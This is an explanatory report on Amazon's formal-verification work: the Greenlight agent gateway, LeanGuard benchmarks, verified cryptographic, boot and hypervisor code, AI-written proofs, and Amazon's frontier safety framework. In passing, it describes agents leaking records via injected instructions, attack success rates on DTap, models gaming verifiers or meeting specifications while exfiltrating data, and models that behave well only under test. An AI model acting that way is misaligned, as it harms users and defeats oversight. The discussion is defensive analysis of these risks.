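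Customers can later supply records of the agent's actions, and Greenlight proposes rule changes for them to approve. Developers can start the process from a coding assistant by typing "govern my agent". Delta Air Lines plans to use the service to check that its agents follow airline policies. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to apply the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks.

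AgentCore Policy and a toolkit that Microsoft released in April 2026 already enforced rules outside the agent, as the analyst Frank Dickson points out in *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet CBINEWS. Dickson considers it a real advance that Greenlight examines the rules before they take effect. Its solver searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, which he calls a typical route to data leaks.

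### Two permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose a shop lets its support agent read customers' records to answer questions about orders, and send email to any address to reply to people who write in. Neither permission alone would let the agent leak a customer's record by email. With both, it can read the record and email it to a stranger, either by mistake or because an incoming message contained a malicious instruction.

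The rules permit each call in this sequence, so checking the calls one at a time finds nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the solver needs a description of how each call changes the situation. Let h mean "the agent has read a record in this session". It starts false, becomes true when the agent reads a record, and then stays true. The agent must not email an outside address while h is true.

| Agent's permissions | Can the event happen? | Reason |
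|---|---|---|
| Read records | No | The agent cannot send email |
| Send email | No | h is always false |
| Both | Yes | The agent reads a record, then sends an email |
| Both, with outside email forbidden once h is true | No | The gateway refuses the email |

The infinitely many sequences of calls an agent could make don't have to be listed. In this example, every history leaves h either true or false, so it is enough to examine the permitted calls in those two cases. In the last row, the gateway permits an outside email only when h is false, so the event cannot happen, however many calls the agent makes. Tiros follows chains of permitted network connections in a similar way.

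The extra rule also blocks useful work, because once the agent has read a customer's record, it can no longer email that customer an answer. The shop could exempt the address in the record, but the gateway would have to get that address from the record and not from the agent. The model is also cruder than a human reviewer. It tracks calls and not the information in them, so it treats every outside email sent after the agent reads a record as a leak, even one that only thanks the customer for waiting. And it would miss a leak by any route it leaves out.

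### Garman's calculation

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, used some arithmetic to argue for Greenlight in his re:Invent keynote. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, reports his claim that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 35 per cent chance of success over 1,000 steps. By the formula that Dalrymple and colleagues use for doubt about a world model, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is

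0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

or about 37 per cent, so Garman's figure is slightly too low. His general point is right. To have a 99 per cent chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. But an agent's errors may come in clusters. Suppose it misunderstands one task in a thousand and gets every step of that task wrong, but makes no errors in the other 999. Its error rate per step is still 0.1 per cent, yet it completes 99.9 per cent of its tasks. An agent that made exactly one error in every task of 1,000 steps would have the same error rate but never complete a task perfectly. Garman also counts any error as failure, although an agent may notice a mistake and correct it.

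Greenlight can prevent only errors that break a rule. An agent that books a flight to the wrong Portland can stay within its budget and still fail. When Greenlight blocks a forbidden call, the agent still has to find a permitted way to do the task or ask for help. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), Preethi C N, an AWS director, says that the service offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". The claim is about how often the gateway applies the rules, not how often agents succeed in their tasks.

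### Whether the rules say what the company meant

Garman also said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That is true once a rule is in formal logic, but Greenlight's customers usually begin with English. André Platzer, a computer scientist specialising in formal verification, objected in IEEE Spectrum that nobody can ever be sure a translation from English into logic is correct. No solver can check the translation, because it can compare a formula only with another formula, not with what the customer meant.

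Greenlight's design partly addresses this problem. The company translates each rule once, before the agent starts work, so its staff have time to examine the result. They can also look at examples, and if a proposed rule would have blocked 40 ordinary refunds last month, they will probably notice that something is wrong. Automated Reasoning checks have to translate each new answer as it arrives, when nobody has time to review the translation.

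How much this helps depends on the reviewers, and Vatsa and colleagues found that people often misread access policies. Greenlight's examples should be easier to judge than raw rules, but recorded calls show only what agents have done before, so they may not reveal a mistake in a rule about a rare situation. The gateway would then enforce the mistaken rule on every call it covers. Dickson makes the same point in CBINEWS, writing that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is correct.

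Some instructions have no good translation. Shashi Bellamkonda of Infotech, another analyst quoted there, contrasts a refund cap, which a finance department can set exactly, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. He adds that security, legal and finance staff must first agree on the rules. Cook found the same with engineering teams.

Bellamkonda would ask AWS what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Greenlight denies access by default, so it blocks attempts to use unapproved tools. Unforeseen uses of an approved tool are harder to stop, because the gateway will let the call through if the rule permitting the tool is broad enough.

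### What Amazon's documentation assumes

Dickson praises AWS for listing the assumptions behind each of Greenlight's results. By his account, the main ones are these:

- Tools report truthfully what they have done. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the error lies outside the proof.
- The rules or the tool calls supply the facts that matter. Greenlight does not know who is a manager unless one of them contains that information.
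- Values have the expected form. A rule written for one spelling of a name does not cover another spelling.
- The agent uses the connections that the customer named. The analysis covers a particular gateway and the environment in which the agent runs, and does not establish that the agent has no access to another gateway.

The solver also fails to answer some questions. AWS says that Dogwood's rules about earlier actions also require the gateway and the tools to be in the same AWS account and region, and any software between them to pass on the information that identifies the session.

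A company can check most of these assumptions or make them true, for example by closing other routes to its tools. The assumption of truthful reports is harder to guarantee because it has to hold every time. By the same arithmetic as Garman's, an identity check that wrongly approved one person in a thousand would probably make at least one mistake in 1,000 checks, and no proof about the rules would prevent it.

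### LeanGuard

LeanGuard is an academic example of such a gate. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (*LEANGUARD*, 2026), most of them at Case Western Reserve University, wrote the rules in Lean and proved that the program applying them follows an independent definition in temporal logic. Cedar's developers rely on testing for the corresponding step. LeanGuard also takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of events, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. If a fact it needs is missing, LeanGuard refuses the call.

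The team tested five of Alibaba's Qwen language models, all small enough to run on modest hardware, on two benchmarks. One, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them, producing 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. The other, DTap, tests whether agents do harm when told to, either by the user or by instructions hidden in data they read. When LeanGuard refused a call in these tests, it told the agent which rule the call had broken and suggested what to do.

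| Result, averaged over five models | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: conversations in which a judge found a policy violation | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: attacks through hidden instructions that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

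On τ²-bench, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that changed the database in violation of the Lean rules. With LeanGuard, they made none. This confirms that the program works, but it is nearly true by definition, since a violation here means a call that LeanGuard would refuse. The judge's results are more informative because they also cover parts of the written policy that the team had not put into Lean. By that measure, LeanGuard removed only about a third of the violations. The judge was a language model and could be wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain.

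On DTap, the guard greatly reduced both attacks and the number of harmless tasks completed. The researchers had let the agents read data but not change it, which stopped most attacks and most of the useful work. On DTap's telecom tasks, which required no changes, the agents completed as many harmless tasks with the guard as without it. Default denial is therefore easy to make safe if one ignores the useful tasks it prevents. A Greenlight customer has to find rules that block harmful calls and still let the agent do its job.

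LeanGuard can also search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable, such as reducing a payment to fit the remaining budget, and prove that the rules allow the new call. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 calls it had refused because of their values, usually within a few thousandths of a second. LeanGuard ran this search on recorded calls, not while agents were working.

### What the gate models and what it leaves out

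A gateway that blocks forbidden tool calls is the closest Amazon has come to Dalrymple and colleagues' design, in which every output must pass a verifier. The gateway blocks the calls directly, whereas Automated Reasoning checks leave enforcement to the customer's software. As with access policies, the rules apply equally to weak and very capable agents.

The world model is a description of the tools, the calls that an agent could make and the order in which it could make them:

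| Subject | What the model includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Any series of calls to the tools it can reach | Its reasoning and what it writes to people |
| The tools | Their names, inputs and reported results | Whether the reports are true, and what happens afterwards |
| People | Facts from a login or a tool call, such as a customer's tier | Whether those facts are correct, and how people respond |
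| Routes to the outside | The connections that the customer named | Any other connection |

For a rule about a single call, this model is close to level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, like the model of access policies. The gateway can block a $300 refund without any assumption about customers or markets. For a rule about a sequence of calls, the solver also has to rely on a description of what each tool does. That description resembles level 3 if experts have audited all of it, although it contains no probabilities.

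The specification is the set of approved rules, which combines features of levels 3 and 5 for the same reasons as in Automated Reasoning checks. When the solver reaches a conclusion about the rules, that conclusion amounts to a formal proof, which is level 9 for the verifier. Whether the conclusion holds while the agent is running also depends on the gateway, whose decision-making program AWS has tested against a verified model.

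The largest omission is what happens after a permitted call. A company can prove that its trading agent never sells shares without approval and never sells more than a set number in an hour. But it would need a model of how other traders react to falling prices to prove that the sales will not help cause a market crash. Greenlight's rules also apply only to the agent's tool calls, not to its words or to what employees do, so an agent that cannot make a payment might still persuade an employee to make it.

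## Proofs about software, from cryptography to AI-written code

A flaw in the underlying software can let someone bypass a rule about data or tool calls, so the Automated Reasoning Group has also proved properties of programs, including encryption code, boot code and the code that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Unlike access policies, programs contain loops, and a solver often needs a hint from a person or a language model before it can prove anything about a loop. More recently, AWS has begun to apply the same methods to code that language models write.

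### Cryptographic code

The TLS protocol encrypts most web traffic. In June 2015 Stephen Schmidt introduced s2n, an open-source implementation of TLS that AWS designed to be small, fast and easy to audit. AWS and the verification company Galois then proved that s2n's code for authenticating messages matches its mathematical definition.

A related library, s2n-bignum, does arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography. RSA, one of the oldest methods of public-key encryption, uses such numbers, and so does Curve25519, an elliptic curve that many secure connections use to agree on a key. Engineers write the library's routines in assembly language, in which each line is a processor instruction, to make them as fast as possible.

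*s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), which turns the library's proofs into a test for language models, explains that they are written in the proof assistant HOL Light. The proofs establish functional correctness, meaning that a routine returns the right number for every permitted input. Because they cover the assembly code itself, they don't rely on a compiler being correct, though they do assume that the processor carries out each instruction according to its formal description.

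Cryptographic code can compute the right answer and still leak secrets. If a routine takes slightly longer when a digit of the secret key is 1, an attacker can learn the key by timing it. More recent HOL Light work on the library therefore covers "constant-time" behaviour, in which the timing does not depend on secrets. It also proves that heavily optimised routines are equivalent to simpler ones that are easier to verify. None of these proofs shows that RSA itself is hard to break. Someone with a fast way to factor large numbers could still read messages encrypted by a perfect implementation.

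### Boot code

Boot code, the first code that runs when a computer starts, is hard to test. *Daniel Schwartz-Narbonne shares how automated reasoning is helping achieve the provable security*, an AWS interview with one of the group's engineers, explains that engineers can observe boot code only through special debugging connections, and that adding code to record what happens may make the program too large for its memory chip.

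The group proved that AWS's boot code is memory-safe, meaning it never writes outside the memory set aside for each variable. If a program copies a 300-byte message into a 256-byte space, the last 44 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and the sender chooses what those bytes contain. Attackers have long used such errors to take control of computers.

The proof uses CBMC, an open-source model checker for C programs. CBMC turns each line of a program into an equation that relates the computer's state before the line to its state afterwards. A solver then looks for starting values that satisfy all the equations and lead to a bad write. Boot code is harder to check because hardware devices can change parts of the memory while the program is running. The engineers worked out with AWS's product teams what the hardware could do, then used symbols to represent every value it might put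 in that memory.

The result covers every boot configuration, device configuration and boot source. It doesn't show that the boot code starts the right program.

AWS reruns the proof whenever a developer changes the code. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* describes the same practice for a library of common C functions. The verification team learned that supplying a correction with each bug it reported was one of the best ways to win over developers.

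### The Nitro Isolation Engine

A hypervisor divides one computer's memory and processors among customers' virtual machines, and a flaw in it could let one customer read another's data. AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component of its hypervisor, in December 2025. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine now runs on all AWS machines that use Graviton5, Amazon's own processor.

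The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. The rest of the hypervisor can't access customers' data directly and has to send requests, known as hypercalls, to the engine. AWS describes the result as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proofs cover only the engine. Verifying the engine alone is still worthwhile because a bug elsewhere in the hypervisor should not expose a customer's memory if every request goes through the engine.

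Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what the group proved:

- Functional correctness: each operation does what its specification requires. It also finishes, stays within its memory and never stops with an error.
- Integrity: an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private data of every other machine unchanged.
- Confidentiality: nobody outside a virtual machine can learn its private data, except for information that it is allowed to release.

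A proof of confidentiality compares pairs of runs. For example, two runs might be identical except that a customer's machine holds the password "apple" in one and "grape" in the other. If an observer outside the machine sees the same things in both runs, those observations cannot reveal the password. The proof establishes this for all possible private data. Testing a single run cannot establish it, because a leak is a difference between what the observer sees in two runs.

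The group wrote the main proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For the locks that stop two processors from changing the same data at once, it used Iris, a logic for concurrent programs, and Verus. *Verus*, by Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, describes the tool as a verifier based on SMT solvers that lets programmers write specifications and proofs in the programming language Rust. Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, reports that Verus was also used for key components of the engine.

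These proofs are closer to the running program than Amazon's early TLA+ work was. Crichton (2026) points out in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* that an engineer can use TLA+ to check a protocol's design but not whether a Rust program follows that design. For the Isolation Engine, the group defined a restricted form of Rust inside Isabelle and proved properties of code in that form.

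The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025. Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the total at about 330,000 in a 2026 conference talk. To keep the work manageable, engineers proved each module separately and then combined the results, according to AWS slides (2026).

Mulligan's announcement described functional correctness as covering all operations, but later accounts are more limited:

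| Status | Parts of the engine |
|---|---|
| Covered by proofs | Core management of virtual machines, power management, various utility requests, and some of the handling of interrupted memory accesses and instructions |
| Still to come | Management of attached devices, and the virtual controller that passes hardware signals to each machine |
| Assumed | The Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly |

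The hardware assumption is substantial. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let one program read another's memory even when the software had no bugs. A proof about a hypervisor rules out such an attack only if its model of the processor includes the behaviour the attack exploits. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs, which would allow them to see exactly what the model includes.

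### Why verified code was often faster

Cook reports that verified software can be faster than the code it replaces, in the AWS article where he describes the limits of proofs. AWS's verified authorization engine is 50 per cent faster than its predecessor. Many engineers expect verified software to be slow, because simple code is easier to prove correct than fast code.

The proofs contributed by making changes less risky. Engineers removed repeated calculations and unnecessary uses of memory, then reran the proofs after each change to confirm that the engine still made the same decisions. Proofs also sped up releases. The team that runs S3's index used to release improvements three or four times a year and now releases them every one to two months. Changes to cryptographic code had often needed months of review. Cook says that verification made RSA faster to run and faster to release, but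 he gives no figure with that claim.

These examples show that a proof need not make software slow. They are weaker evidence that proofs usually make it faster, because Cook chose successful cases and AWS might have gained some speed by rewriting a system that had evolved over 15 years, even without a proof.

### Loop invariants

CBMC handles a loop by writing out each pass, up to a fixed limit. If the loop can never exceed the limit, this covers every run. Otherwise, CBMC could miss a bug that first appears in a later pass. A proof for any number of passes needs a loop invariant, a statement about the program's variables that remains true however many times the loop has run.

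Take a program that adds up the first n odd numbers, where n is zero or more. It begins with s = 0 and i = 0, then runs this loop:

```
while i < n:
    s = s + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
```

The aim is to prove that s equals n² when the loop ends. A suitable invariant is

s = i² ∧ i ≤ n

The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant is true on entry. Both s and i are 0, so s = i², and n is at least 0.
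2. Each pass preserves it. Suppose that it is true and the loop runs again, so i < n. The new value of s is i² + 2i + 1, which is (i + 1)², and the new value of i is i + 1. So s is again the square of i. Since i was a whole number below n, its new value is at most n.
3. It is strong enough to imply the result. The loop stops only when i is no longer less than n. The invariant also requires i ≤ n, so i = n and therefore s = n².

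Steps 1 and 2 form an induction like the one a proof assistant would check for the same fact about odd numbers. A solver can handle each step because none involves an unknown number of passes. Proving that the loop eventually stops requires a separate argument, which here is that n − i falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.

The hard part is choosing the invariant. A statement can be true on every pass and still be useless. For example, s is always a perfect square, but that fact alone fails step 2. If s were 9 and i were 5, the next value of s would be 20, which isn't a square. The loop never reaches s = 9 with i = 5, but the solver can't rule that case out using only the proposed invariant. Specifying that s is the square of i excludes it.

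The proof also treats s as a mathematical integer. A tool that models a signed 32-bit register exactly would reject the program unless the specification limited n to 46,340, the largest number whose square fits.

*Kani* (Zech, 2026) describes a model checker for Rust that models values exactly and uses CBMC as its engine. Engineers can use loop invariants to extend a check from a limited number of loop iterations to any number. They can also write contracts, which state what a function needs and what it must deliver. In case studies on industrial projects, contracts let engineers prove that functions gave the right results, not just that they didn't crash, and revealed six previously unknown bugs. A campaign to verify Rust's standard library runs more than 16,000 such checks on every code change.

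### What language models contribute

Finding invariants used to depend on specialists, but language models are unusually well suited to it. A model can propose an invariant, and if the verifier can't confirm all three steps, its error message helps the model try again. A bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, provided the verifier is sound and the model can't alter the specification or tell the verifier to skip a step. Cook's Terminator used a similar cycle of guessing and checking, without a language model.

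According to *VeriSoftBench* (2026), the DafnyBench benchmark tests this skill in Dafny, the language of Amazon's authorization engine. Even before the current generation of models, Tegmark and his co-authors (2025) reported that success at verification in Dafny had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. They also tested what they call "vericoding", in which a model writes both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the work to a solver, while a proof in Lean usually has to supply more of the steps.

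By November 2026, AI agents could prove properties of a large existing program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents worked on the machine code, so their proofs don't assume that the compiler is correct. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, roughly 20 times the length of the Isolation Engine's proofs. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, since AI-written proofs may be long-winded. But it does show that the supply of skilled labour no longer limits the size of a proof as it once did.

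People still had to guide the agent that wrote the specifications. Anyone relying on the result has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of machine instructions. Lean checks the other 6.5 million lines.

### BenchProofer and the missing specification

Most developers judge AI-written code by running tests, but a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. On 16 November 2026, Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) presented an open-source tool that turns existing test suites into verification tasks. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and applies it to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source Python projects. Each fault comes with an English description, a known fix and tests hidden from the AI system being evaluated.

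One of the faults caused a plotting library to cut off part of a histogram, because it calculated the limits of the plot from only some of the points. BenchProofer's specification for the correction has two main requirements:

- every point lies inside the plot's limits;
- each of the four limits touches at least one point.

An AI system that wrote only the first requirement could prove that a program meets its specification even if the program draws every plot a kilometre wide. The second requirement rules out such a program.

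BenchProofer proves properties only of the code that a correction changes. For each other function that this code calls, it states an assumption about the function's behaviour and tests the assumption on many inputs. The proof applies to a version of the correction written in the verifier's own language, whereas the project runs ordinary Python. BenchProofer compares the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs and has language models search for differences. The evidence that they behave the same therefore comes from testing, as it does for Cedar's Lean model and Rust program.

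Ma and colleagues then gave the tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still violated the specification on some input. The model resolved 85.0 per cent of the bugs unaided and 95.1 per cent when given a correct formal specification. Asking it to write its own specification and verify against that brought no improvement.

Some of the ten-point gain probably comes from information a developer would not normally have, because the agent that wrote the correct specifications had seen the known corrections and the hidden tests. BenchProofer does reject any specification that reveals the correction. Still, the result is better evidence that good specifications are valuable than that they are easy to get.

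Only 56 per cent of the specifications that Claude wrote for itself passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour, like the histogram rule without its second half. Ma and colleagues report that 92 per cent of specifications for unresolved faults failed the audit, as did 51 per cent of those for resolved faults. Those two rates imply that fewer than half passed overall, so they cannot describe the same set of specifications as the 56 per cent. Both sets of figures still suggest that language models, which can now find many proofs, often fail to state everything that needs proving.

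### Kiro and code that nobody has read

Some engineers already rely on checks instead of reading AI-written code. In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026) describes a small library he produced with Kiro, AWS's coding agent. The library manages leases, which each give one machine the sole right to do a job for a limited time. The work took him about three hours and Kiro a day. He has not read any of the implementation, but he expects the library to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else he has written in 30 years as a professional.

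The library also illustrates a limit on what correct code can guarantee. A program that uses it has to check that it still holds the lease and then finish its work within a certain time. If the program pauses for too long after the check, another machine may have taken over, even though the library worked correctly. Brooker added a second method, in which the database rejects changes from any machine that has lost the lease. This removes the assumption about timing, but only for data in the same database.

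### Project C2

AWS announced Project C2, short for Project Code Confidence, on 30 November 2026. It looks for rare bugs in software that does many things at once, and is open to a limited number of AWS customers. Brooker and his colleague Soonho Kong report that it found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. They say such bugs tend to be in failure-handling code, which seldom runs but matters most when something has gone wrong.

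KBY Technologies' *AWS Project C2 Claims 800 Bugs Found in 22 Open Source Projects* (2026) sets out how the tool works:

1. It reads the code and documentation to work out what the system should do.
2. It tries to prove that the code does this.
3. If the proof fails, it either revises its account of what the system should do or treats the failure as a bug.
4. It writes a test that makes the bug occur in the real program.
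5. It rates how serious the bug is.
6. It writes a correction, tests it and proves it correct.

*AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a bug in a database that keeps its data in memory and copies it to disk. When a copy failed, the database set an error flag. A background process could later clear the flag and let new writes continue, even though some earlier data might never have reached the disk. If the server then restarted, that data could be lost.

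In another bug, a server that had just lost its role as leader kept processing a list of expired leases, even though the new leader had reassigned some of the resources. A company that meant to run one payment processor could end up running two and charge its customers twice. An ordinary test would find this only if the change of leader happened at exactly the wrong moment.

The test in step 4 makes each reported bug credible, because a developer can run it and see the failure. However, AWS hasn't named the projects, said how many bugs their maintainers confirmed, or published a false alarm rate. KBY Technologies notes that the claim to find bugs "that even the most advanced AI models aren't finding" is AWS's own. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published two days after the launch, compared four ways of using language models to find bugs that break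 a program's implicit rules, and the simplest worked best. The study didn't test Project C2, so it doesn't refute AWS's claim, but it gives a reason for a direct comparison on the same code.

Finding 800 bugs also doesn't prove that none remain, or put an upper limit on how many do. A large count may even suggest that there are many more. AWS has run the tool on hundreds of codebases and found similar bugs in nearly all of them. To show that a kind of bug is absent, the proof in step 2 has to succeed, and its value then depends on the description of the system's purpose in step 1.

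That account comes from a language model, which reads the same code it is meant to judge. If the model mistakes a real bug for a false alarm in step 3, it will revise the specification to permit the bug, and the proof may then succeed. Mistaking a false alarm for a real bug only wastes some of a developer's time. Project C2 is therefore more reliable when it reports a bug than when it reports none, unless someone who knows the system has reviewed the specification.

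### Programs, specifications and the models that write them

In proofs about programs, the world model describes the programming language, the processor and the devices that can affect the program. The Isolation Engine's model resembles level 3 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale if experts have audited it fully, though it needs no probabilities. Level 4 would require proving that the description of the processor follows from the physics of the chip. None of these models covers what people do with the software.

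The specifications differ more. Those for the cryptographic library and the Isolation Engine are at level 3 because they are formal rules for limited properties. AI systems write the specifications for Project C2 and BenchProofer, but level 5 requires people to audit every part, and BenchProofer's auditors are language models. The verifier reaches level 9 when it produces a proof, but when Project C2 only finds bugs, it is doing advanced testing.

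Verified software is also a near-term goal of the guaranteed safe AI programme. Program translation is one of the worked examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Tegmark co-wrote both that paper and the vericoding benchmark. Verified software could also help contain AI systems. The Isolation Engine's proofs, like proofs about access policies, would still hold if a virtual machine contained a highly capable AI agent, as long as the assumptions about the compiler and hardware were true. They wouldn't rule out harm through network connections the agent was allowed to use.

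A proof also lets people use a program without trusting whoever wrote it, which is valuable when the writer is an AI system. But the proof covers only that program, and does not make the model less likely to write a harmful one later. Even the verified program is safe only in the ways that its specification covers. If the specification requires a function to return the right total but does not mention network access, a model could write a function that meets the specification and also sends the customer's data to a stranger.

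## How Amazon assesses the dangers of its own frontier models

Amazon also trains its own language models, and proofs about gateways and hypervisors don't show what those models could help someone do. The company uses its Frontier Model Safety Framework to judge whether a model could help build a weapon or attack a computer network. It published this policy for the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The evidence it has collected under the policy comes from tests, not proofs.

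### Whether Amazon is a frontier developer

Nova has been Amazon's main family of models since 2024. In its technical report on the second generation, released in December 2025, Amazon said the range extended to "frontier-level intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* that six months later Amazon's head of AI, Peter DeSantis, conceded that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and said he hoped to close the gap within a year. In July 2026 Amazon began retiring most of the Nova models, including the high-end Nova Premier. *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) attributes this news to a Business Insider report that cited people familiar with the matter. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon would concentrate on one new frontier model.

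On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for software engineering and AI agents. Ergo is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained network and run or modify it. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, it scored 74.2 per cent, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, it scored 20.5 per cent, compared with 72.6 for Fable 5.2. DeSantis said Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models, and it scores 38 on a widely used index of overall capability, behind the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, as Gupta notes in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*.

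DeSantis defines the frontier as a combination of capability, speed and cost (Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). That definition is less useful for judging danger than for choosing a model for a business, because a slow and expensive model could still help design a weapon. By capability alone, Amazon is near the frontier in coding and well behind in long tasks. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, says that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone" (Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*).

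Amazon endorsed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they agreed not to develop or deploy it at all.

Laws usually set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A common way to estimate the computation is to multiply six operations by the number of active parameters (the numbers the network uses to process a given piece of text) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters,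 so it would have crossed the EU threshold after about 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. Crossing California's threshold would take about 300 trillion tokens, which is probably more than Amazon used, although later stages of training also count toward the total.

Many of the models that AWS customers use come from other companies. Bedrock serves Anthropic's Claude models, several Chinese models and, as Amazon announced, open-weight models from OpenAI. Amazon's framework covers only Amazon's own models, so the others depend on their developers' policies, where these exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese developers.

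### Three thresholds

Amazon's framework lists three dangers and sets a "Critical Capability Threshold" for each. "Uplift" here means an improvement in what people can do with the model over what they could do with public research and existing tools such as internet search.

| Danger | What a model at the threshold could do | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Instruct a non-expert well enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Helping a non-expert with only some of the steps |
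| Offensive cyber operations | Enable a moderately skilled person to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them | Helping someone exploit a vulnerability that is already public |
| Automated AI research and development | Replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that pose severe risks | Doing most of the research under human direction |

The third threshold is especially high. A model that did nine-tenths of the work of building its successor would not reach it, even though such a model might speed up AI development enormously.

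The framework also restricts only deployment. Amazon promises not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while the Seoul commitments refer to developing a model as well as deploying it. The difference matters most for automated research, because a company could use a model to build its successor without releasing either.

All three thresholds concern what people could do with a model or what it could do for AI research, and none covers a model that deceives its developers or resists their control. Dalrymple and colleagues worry most about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, but that behaviour alone would not cross any of the thresholds.

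### How the framework works

Amazon has committed to testing its frontier models during training and before release, and to retesting them before any major update. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most a model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards, and a "safeguards evaluation" then tests whether they are adequate. If they aren't, the company will not deploy the model.

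There are three kinds of tests. Automated benchmarks give every model the same questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without the model.

Under the framework, Amazon also removes dangerous material from the training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and filters what users send and what the model returns. It tries to make models hard for customers to retrain for harmful purposes. It also secures the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

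When a model exceeds a threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice-president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president runs the team whose launch the finding would hurt. Amazon's senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. The framework provides for outside testers but does not give any of them a veto.

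### What formal methods do in the framework

Formal methods have no role in the framework's thresholds, evaluations or release decisions. They appear only in an appendix on Amazon's general security practices. Amazon writes there that its engineering teams often rerun correctness proofs automatically when they change code. It lists components it has verified, including encryption algorithms, authorization systems and network security libraries, and says it rejects any update to this code that fails a proof. It also mentions using automated reasoning "to help manage the problem of hallucinations", and cites the preview of Automated Reasoning checks in a footnote.

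The proofs contribute indirectly to the framework's aims by helping to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but they don't show whether a model is dangerous. Amazon encrypts its models' weights and restricts access to them, and errors in the encryption or authorization software could let someone steal the weights. The framework's main text says that security for frontier models will build on the practices in the appendix.

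This benefit mostly disappears with Ergo, because Amazon publishes the weights. People who run Ergo on their own machines avoid Amazon's filters and monitoring. The only safeguards left are those that Amazon trained into the model, and users can try to train them out. Amazon cannot recall downloaded copies. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends mainly on the limits of its capabilities, which makes the maximal capability evaluation more important than for a model that Amazon keeps on its own servers. Ergo's speciality, software engineering, is also the skill most relevant to the thresholds for cyber operations and AI research.

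### Nova Premier

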